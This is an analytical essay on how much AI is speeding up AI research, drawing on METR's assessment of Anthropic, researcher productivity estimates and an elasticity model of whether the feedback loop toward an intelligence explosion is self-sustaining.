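When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. When σ is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same output.

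The calculation also provides some evidence about σ. If coding and other work had to go together in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled. Kwa thinks Anthropic's researchers probably still spend more than 17% of their time on code, which would put σ above 0.5. That would rule out the most severe bottleneck from human tasks, at least between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. The calculation does not measure how well researchers can replace compute.

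The result is much more sensitive to c, the share of a researcher's time that coding used to take. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. The uplift is 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. For the uplift to exceed 2, coding must have taken more than a third of the time, even if every line of code is as valuable as before.

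Growth in the amount of code may overstate growth in useful output, because AI often writes longer code for the same purpose. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. Among the ten developers who did both kinds of task, code was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times, which would reduce the 8-fold growth in Anthropic's code output to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the uplift is then between 1.84 and 2.08.

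Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. He is more worried that researchers now write many programs of little value, or spend more time coding because it has become fun. He estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding tools alone, and says AI help with other tasks would raise it. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

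An uplift of 2.5 would fall well short of doubling the pace of research. With Greenblatt's weights, it would make research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. With a weight of one third on labour, doubling the pace would take an uplift of 8. This probably explains why Anthropic reported in the Claude Mythos Preview system card in April that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress, even though its researchers were producing far more code.

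### How reliable are researchers' own estimates?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than Kwa infers. In a company survey in March 2026, the median employee estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold. By October, employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

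METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason to distrust such estimates. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown itself is poor evidence about AI in late 2026, because the trial used much weaker models and Kwa attributes part of the effect to developers' inexperience with the tools. METR has since found that it can no longer measure the effect with this kind of trial, because developers want to use AI so much. But developers may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and there is now no randomised evidence to correct for this.

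Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected AI to make it 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR thinks this may be because they had the earlier trial in mind. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and found tentative signs that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

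The October polls are even weaker evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Even if every answer were accurate, a 12-fold uplift would make research only about four times as fast with Greenblatt's weights, and 2.3 times as fast with a weight of one third on labour.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

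Measuring the pace of progress directly avoids guessing how much a line of code or an hour of a researcher's time is worth, but it requires data that companies normally keep secret, including results for models they have not released. Anthropic gave METR access to such data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of how much AI is speeding up research at an AI company.

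Over these eleven weeks, METR held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. Its staff did not try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic refused a small number of their requests for data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said it would not surprise them if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is a judgement based on all the evidence they saw, much of which is not public.

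The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This result depends partly on unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept growing at the old rate. A single jump would be weak evidence about future progress. The newer internal models make this explanation less likely because they continue the steeper trend. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

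The published interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR's estimate also drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on the AI site Bot Mutiny. METR considers two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration was measurement error.

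### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute each year, but it was already doing so before October 2025. Before METR's assessment, Todd had argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point, which an unusually large increase in training compute might explain.

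Even with training compute ruled out, several possible causes besides AI remain. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. New data or a research breakthrough could also have helped. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez's account of the assessment in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, these other causes could have started the acceleration but do not explain why it has lasted so long.

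METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One reason to think AI plays a large part is that it has changed which experiments people run. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to program, and they now try far more of them.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional 1.0, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. If the pace is actually 1.3 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.24 times.

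METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and progress also depends on growing compute. A rough calculation shows how much AI would have to contribute. Suppose that the growth of Anthropic's index before October 2025 was divided between software and training compute in the same way as Tadepalli estimates for time horizons:

1. At the old pace, software contributes 0.46 and compute 0.54.
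2. AI adds 0.8 to the pace by speeding up software research, while the contribution of compute stays the same.
3. Software therefore contributes 1.26, which is 2.7 times as much as before.
4. With Greenblatt's weights and no additional boost to compute for experiments, this takes an uplift of about 6.

That is far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5, but about half of what employees reported in October. An uplift of 2.5 would fit an overall acceleration of about 1.4. The two estimates could both be right, because Kwa counted only help with coding and used data from the spring, and the models had improved by October. AI may also be helping researchers choose better experiments, which would make each unit of compute more useful. But the comparison suggests that a full doubling requires either a very large uplift or a larger role for other causes than METR's central estimates allow.

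### Limits of the evidence

The public cannot check METR's central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from its report of about 100 pages. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

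Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. According to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ETV Bharat, he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

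METR's independence has some limits too. It depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through.

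The index mostly covers tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. Developers can train models especially well on such tasks, so scores may have risen faster than models' ability to do open-ended work. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes it harder to measure the best ones. However, METR notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

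The estimate of 1.9 may exaggerate the acceleration, because METR sees reasons to think that Anthropic's progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, was unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than the rate measured then, the estimate falls to about 1.5. But METR could also have underestimated the current pace, because some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended.

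METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if the finding is right, it covers only one year and does not show whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

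### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace at which the company's models improve, so it matters whether the acceleration is slightly below or slightly above 2. Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against model theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reaches that threshold.

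In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. It particularly criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Later estimates were closer to 2.

| Date (2026) | Source | Estimated pace compared with the past |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Mythos Preview | well short of 2 |
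| August | Anthropic's public risk report | faster, but not yet 2 |
| August | Private version of that report | just below 2, possibly above |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| November | METR | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration overall. In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

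On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based the decision in the filing on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The filing therefore reports a precautionary decision under the safety policy, not a new measurement showing that AI has doubled the pace.

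### What AI can do without researchers

Most of the acceleration METR describes comes from AI helping people. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life", early results suggesting this could change soon.

OpenAI also reports extensive help from AI, with people still directing the work and setting the priorities. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

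Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on more independent work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

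Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents succeed, and Anthropic was using newer models internally by October. The results do not contradict METR's finding, because agents that fail to produce an acceptable paper on their own may still save researchers weeks of programming. But a company that counted only code or completed experiments would have recorded both projects as almost entirely automated.

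## Is today's feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, but the company has also kept hiring people and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute, and a doubled pace can fall well short of that.

Suppose growth in staff and compute alone would raise a company's models by 10 points a year on some index of capability. Better models do more research, so suppose also that each point gained leads to another half a point. The 10 points then bring 5 more, those bring 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. This doubles the pace, but each round of feedback is half as large as the last, so progress would fade if staff and compute stopped growing. If each point led to more than one further point, progress would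 keep speeding up even with the same staff and compute.

A single measurement of the pace is not enough to distinguish these cases, because a runaway acceleration would also double the pace before tripling it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to estimate how strong the feedback is.

### The loop and its threshold

In their model, more research makes training algorithms more efficient, greater efficiency gives more capable models, and more capable models do more research. Each of these links has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%:

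- a is the rise in capability for each 1% of efficiency.
- b is the rise in research effort for each 1% of capability.
- r is the long-run rise in efficiency for each 1% of research effort.

Research effort, R, combines human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into one number. The threshold follows from the idea production function:

1. With outside inputs fixed, research effort grows in proportion to A^(ab), where A is efficiency.
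2. The growth rate of A is R^λ / A^β, so it is proportional to A^(λab−β).
3. The growth rate rises with A if λab is greater than β, which is the same as r · a · b > 1.

The condition for full automation, r > 1, is the special case where ab = 1, meaning that 1% better software always supplies 1% more research. While people still do much of the work, ab can be far lower. Even a high r cannot start an acceleration if more capable models add little to research.

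### What today's numbers give

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. They use a 2024 estimate that the efficiency of training algorithms triples every year, and assume that research effort also triples, because staff at the leading companies and the supply of AI chips have both grown about that fast.

To estimate a, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), treating each additional point as the same percentage gain. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives an a of about 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling efficiency adds just as much.

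There is almost no direct evidence on b, so they calculate how high it would have to be for the feedback to sustain itself. With r at 1 and a at 6.5, the product exceeds 1 if b is above 0.15. Each additional ECI point would then have to raise research output by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

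Past gains appear to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's employees estimated this spring that AI had raised their output fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, or 0.087 with continuous compounding. The product is therefore:

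1 × 6.5 × 0.087 = 0.56

By this estimate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining now, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger. In a separate note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part.

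### How much the result depends on the inputs

The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures the output of people, who are only one input to research. The table shows the product for lower estimates, including Kwa's 2.5-fold uplift from coding tools and Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour. The last column replaces the tripling of efficiency with a newer estimate of a tenfold yearly rise across all stages of development, which Cunningham and colleagues list but do not use.

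| Gain in research output over 16 ECI points | Product if efficiency triples each year | Product if efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (employees' estimate) | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2.1-fold (employees' estimate, with labour weighted at 0.55) | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 2.5-fold (Kwa's estimate) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 1.7-fold (Kwa's estimate, with labour weighted at 0.55) | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds 1, and it relies on a figure for people's output that is probably too high and treats it as research output. But the range is wide, and much of the spread comes from r, which many discussions of AI's usefulness to researchers leave out. If efficiency really rises tenfold a year while research effort triples, r is about 2.1, and each ECI point has to add only about 7% to research output to reach 1.

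Averaging over 16 points may also obscure a recent rise in b. Cunningham and colleagues expect b to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the employees' entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the product over those points would be 1.13. The number of points is also uncertain, because the employees' estimate comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, while the index score is for Opus 4.8.

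The value of a could be too high for a company with fixed hardware, because better algorithms have often helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms improve models only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, a would eventually fall to zero and the loop would stop. They add that developers may have found algorithms suited to larger runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and might find different ones if they knew their compute was fixed.

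### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop requires AI systems to be good only at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which contribute to algorithmic research, from broad capabilities, which contribute to the economy. The product of elasticities uses only the narrow ones.

Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones do not. Suppose the growth rate of efficiency rises by 0.2% for each 1% gain in efficiency, so the narrow feedback loop sustains itself. Suppose also that each 1% gain reduces the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%, perhaps because models lack data about most practical work. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by about 0.1% for each 1% gain in efficiency, even as AI research speeds up.

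The narrow capabilities would probably include other work that computers can check quickly, such as programming, games and much of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But a narrow acceleration could still become broad. For example, a system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover how models can learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

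AI may also be good at only some parts of algorithmic research, which could produce a temporary speedup instead of a lasting acceleration. If training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI reduces the compute for one of them to almost zero, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Further progress then depends on the step AI cannot improve. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already achieves 50% of a chip's maximum performance can at most double its efficiency.

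### Does the loop need to be five to ten times stronger?

In a September essay on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. This corresponds to a product between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 0.56 in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. But cautious inputs to the same model give results in Naam's range. The lowest figure in the table is 0.20, and giving labour a weight of one third instead of 0.55 reduces it to 0.12.

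One of Naam's reasons is that every step of improving AI has diminishing returns. According to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he also argues that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money. But this argument depends on the scale used to measure capability. With *a* at 6.5, every five ECI points take about 2.2 times as much compute, so a steady rise in the index does require exponential growth in compute. However, by a rule of thumb that Naam cites from Epoch, five points also double the length of task that a model can complete. Measured by task length, 2.2 times as much compute therefore doubles capability, and the returns hardly diminish.

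The product of elasticities avoids this problem if both links that involve capability use the same scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that changing the scale moves a and b in opposite directions and leaves their product the same. We can therefore ignore capability and ask how much research output rises when efficiency doubles. If r is 1, output must also double for the feedback to sustain itself. It rises by 47% if the product is 0.56, and by only 7% to 15% if the product is in Naam's range.

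Once the pace of progress has settled, feedback of strength p multiplies it by 1/(1−p), which is why a strength of one half doubled the pace in the example at the start of this section. Naam's range therefore implies that AI has made progress only 11% to 25% faster. METR's central estimates imply that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, which requires a p of 0.44. The low end of METR's range, about 1.24 times, requires a p of 0.19, which is within Naam's range. These values of p assume that the pace has settled. A sudden improvement in AI tools can raise the pace for a while even if the feedback is weak, and if the pace is still climbing, p could be higher than these figures.

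As direct evidence of how much research AI can do alone, Naam cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without human intervention, models completed 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At an 80% success rate, they could handle tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Epoch's rule of thumb would predict about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Naam also notes that Anthropic's models led or collaborated on more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completed none of them fully autonomously.

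The gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as forecasts of full automation. In a later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds newer data from OpenAI and Google and finds that OpenAI's actual task length grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. He accepts that OpenAI's tasks and METR's benchmark tasks are not directly comparable. Feedback can still be strong when task lengths are short. If a researcher must correct an AI system every 15 minutes but still finishes a week's work in two days, research effort has risen a lot.

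### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, makes a different sceptical argument. He accepts that AI will become central to its own development, but writes that a runaway process requires models to keep producing better models, each generation to bring larger gains than the last, and the loop to lose no efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

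His first source of friction is that automated research is too narrow. An AI agent can lower a model's prediction error on a test set by trying many changes to the training program, but a model with lower error is not always more useful to people, let alone better at designing the next model. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, each gain in efficiency may bring less of the capability that research needs.

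Lambert thinks the best researchers are valuable because they make many ideas work together, which is harder than improving one score. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks. An agent that quickly achieves the first 97% to 99% could appear to have nearly finished, even though most of the difficult work would be left to people.

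He also relies on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that understanding intelligence gets harder the more scientists learn about it. The evidence he quotes is that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support, since a fall in patents per person does not show how quickly AI research gets harder.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that provides better evidence that automated research can hit diminishing returns. METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but nearly stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars per run. If this is typical, running more AI researchers would soon add little, and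 making them cheaper to run would do little to strengthen the feedback loop. More capable models could still strengthen it. However, the curve of the agents' progress against spending comes from a single run, on a program that people had already optimised heavily.

Lambert does not estimate how much the loop loses at each step, so he cannot show that the product is below 1. His forecast of linear progress also depends on the scale used, because a straight line in ECI points is exponential growth in task length. METR found that Anthropic's index scores now rise faster than before, which is evidence against a straight line even on that scale. But Lambert wrote in March and expected a year or more of rapid progress, so a temporary acceleration would not contradict him.

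### The case that the threshold is near

Chan and colleagues are more worried. They write that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" it. This judgement rests on the view that the product is rising quickly. It is not independent evidence that the product is close to 1, because the only source they cite for it is the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. They also treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion, so a product slightly above 1 might not be enough to compress years of progress into months.

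There is some evidence that the link from AI capability to research is strengthening. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic tests that compared decisions about AI research made by AI models and human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies probably would not move that much compute from experiments to AI agents unless they found the agents useful, although the starting share may have been tiny.

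After METR published its assessment in November, some forecasters concluded that full automation was close. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an AI system that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now expect such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also predicts very rapid progress soon.

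These forecasts rely heavily on one assessment of one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR found that AI was speeding up research that people still direct. To predict full automation within about a year, forecasters have to assume that AI will soon acquire the judgement it still lacks. Full automation would then lead to self-sustaining progress only if r is high enough. The blogger thezvi shares the forecasters' general view but puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline instead of a possibility.

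The forecasters reasonably point out that their recent errors have tended to underestimate the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR also thinks the pace could by default accelerate further, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat.

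The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect b to jump. According to Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved suddenly because they could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that an automated researcher, working faster and without rest, could do about 50 times as much each week as a person. By contrast, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Both claims could be true, because research effort might grow fast enough to compensate.

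### Would newer data change the answer?

Cunningham and colleagues finished their September version before METR's assessment, and several newer figures bear on their inputs. The most relevant to b comes from the October polls covered by The Indian Express. Anthropic's employees reported a productivity gain from the best internal model that was twice as large as the gain from Claude Mythos 5. With r at 1 and a at 6.5, a doubling of research output meets the threshold only if the new model scores at most about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. If labour has a weight of 0.55, the limit is about 2.5 points. The polls could therefore indicate a product near 1, but only if a small gain in the index made people twice as productive, and the answers are too unreliable to establish that.

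Newer data could move r in either direction. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, METR's estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress remain secret, but in late November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining has improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The data could help researchers estimate efficiency, but they would also need to know each model's training compute, because larger training runs also lower perplexity.

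The 100-fold rise in OpenAI's use of coding models suggests that research effort now grows faster than the assumed threefold a year, which would lower the estimate of r. But that estimate divides efficiency growth by growth in research effort, and this formula holds only while progress is steady. During an acceleration, efficiency has not yet caught up with the extra research, so the formula gives too low a value.

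None of these figures replaces the original inputs with better measurements. AI companies could supply most of those, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

- the compute used to train models released since 2024, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of training run;
- yearly research spending and an index of input prices, with the spending divided between staff, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers;
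- the number of researchers and engineers at each level of seniority;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how well autonomous systems do on real training problems;
- randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity.

To estimate b, a company would have to run trials in which some of its researchers use the newest model and others use the previous one, then compare how much research they complete. Most existing studies instead compare work with AI to work without it. Spending data would be easier to provide and would improve the estimate of r.

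Randomised trials could measure how well research labour and compute replace each other, but they would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the number of AI agents instead of the number of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

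## Could automation reverse the decline in other sciences and industries?

A field that gets machine researchers from outside can sustain steady progress even if r is below 1, as long as its research labour grows fast enough. How much labour it needs depends on why its research productivity is falling. The usual explanations are that easy discoveries run out, newcomers have more to learn, researchers duplicate each other's work, and trials and rules make testing expensive. Machines could avoid some of these problems but not others.

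### Easy discoveries run out

The search for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) is an unusually clear example of a field that seems to have run short of easy discoveries. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the number of operations grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians try to prove lower values of ω (omega). According to METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the best proven value fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total.

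The exponent can't go below 2, because a program has to read all n² numbers, and nobody knows how close to 2 it can get. The known methods may therefore have little room left for improvement, even if a much better one exists. Machines could help by finding that better method, but if they only refined the known ones, even a million machines might lower the exponent only slightly.

In drug development, past successes can leave little room for new drugs even when there are plenty of new ideas. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, explains that a drug becomes much cheaper when its patent expires, so a new drug for the same disease has to beat a cheap one that already works. Companies launched nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions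 in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Companies have therefore turned to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has long been less successful.

Scannell sees no shortage of chemical compounds to try or of biological mechanisms that drugs could target. Machines that propose more compounds would add to an already plentiful supply, and new drugs would still have to improve on the old ones.

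Automation can sometimes open up new areas of research. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who found that basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, compared with proteins whose structure was already available. The easy discoveries in these new areas will also run out.

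### More to learn before contributing

Each new researcher has to learn what earlier ones discovered. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008). As a field grows, newcomers can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years for research. They can also specialize more narrowly, but then they need colleagues who know the rest. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed the architecture of the first microprocessor at Intel but did not know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed another engineer, Federico Faggin, to do it.

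Benjamin Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, and found birth dates for about 55,000 of the inventors. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technology categories. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents, which suggests they had become more specialised.

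Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge were no older at their first patent than inventors elsewhere, but they specialised more and worked in larger teams. Jones argues that fewer people would enter a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so people in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead of studying longer.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the decline in research productivity this could explain:

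1. If an inventor's career lasts 35 years, starting 0.66 years later each decade costs about 2% of it per decade, or 0.2% a year.
2. If a patent in 1999 was worth as much as one in 1975 but took 35% more people, output per person fell by about 1.2% a year.
3. Together that is 1.4% a year. Research productivity in the US economy fell by about 5% a year, so the burden of knowledge would explain a little over a quarter of the decline.

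The true share could be larger, because specialists may also have fewer good ideas, or smaller, because teams may have grown for other reasons. The age data are less reliable than the team sizes, because the inventors whose birth dates Jones could find were not a random sample.

Automation could relieve this burden more easily than it could address any other cause of the decline. One model can learn from the literature of every field, and each new copy starts with that knowledge. People who use such a model also need less training. METR quotes Anthropic's account of engineers without formal security training who asked Claude Mythos Preview to find serious software flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. But METR warns that such stories can leave out the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

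Scientists who use AI already work in smaller teams and lead projects sooner, as we would expect if AI lightened the burden of knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, and uses a language model to identify the 0.75% that used AI methods. The teams behind those papers were 19% smaller on average. Junior scientists who used AI first led a project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't use it.

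However, most of the reduction in team size came from junior members, whose number fell from 2.9 to 2.0 per team. AI may have taken over data processing from assistants without giving anyone broader knowledge of their field. Most of the papers also used older AI methods, such as image classifiers, that contain no knowledge of the scientific literature. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish whether AI caused the differences they found.

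### Duplicated effort

Duplicated effort is one reason λ can be below 1. Machines could reduce duplication if one system tracked what every copy had tried, but they could increase it if scientists with similar tools all converged on the same questions.

Hao and colleagues find that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations, but their work shows signs of converging on similar topics. To measure the range of topics, the study used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. A batch of AI papers spanned 4.63% less of this space than a batch of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, and some lay very close together, which suggests that researchers were unknowingly doing overlapping work.

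Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to the availability of data. AI methods need a lot of data, so scientists apply them where it already exists. They use AI less to study rare events or the origins of natural phenomena, where data is scarcer.

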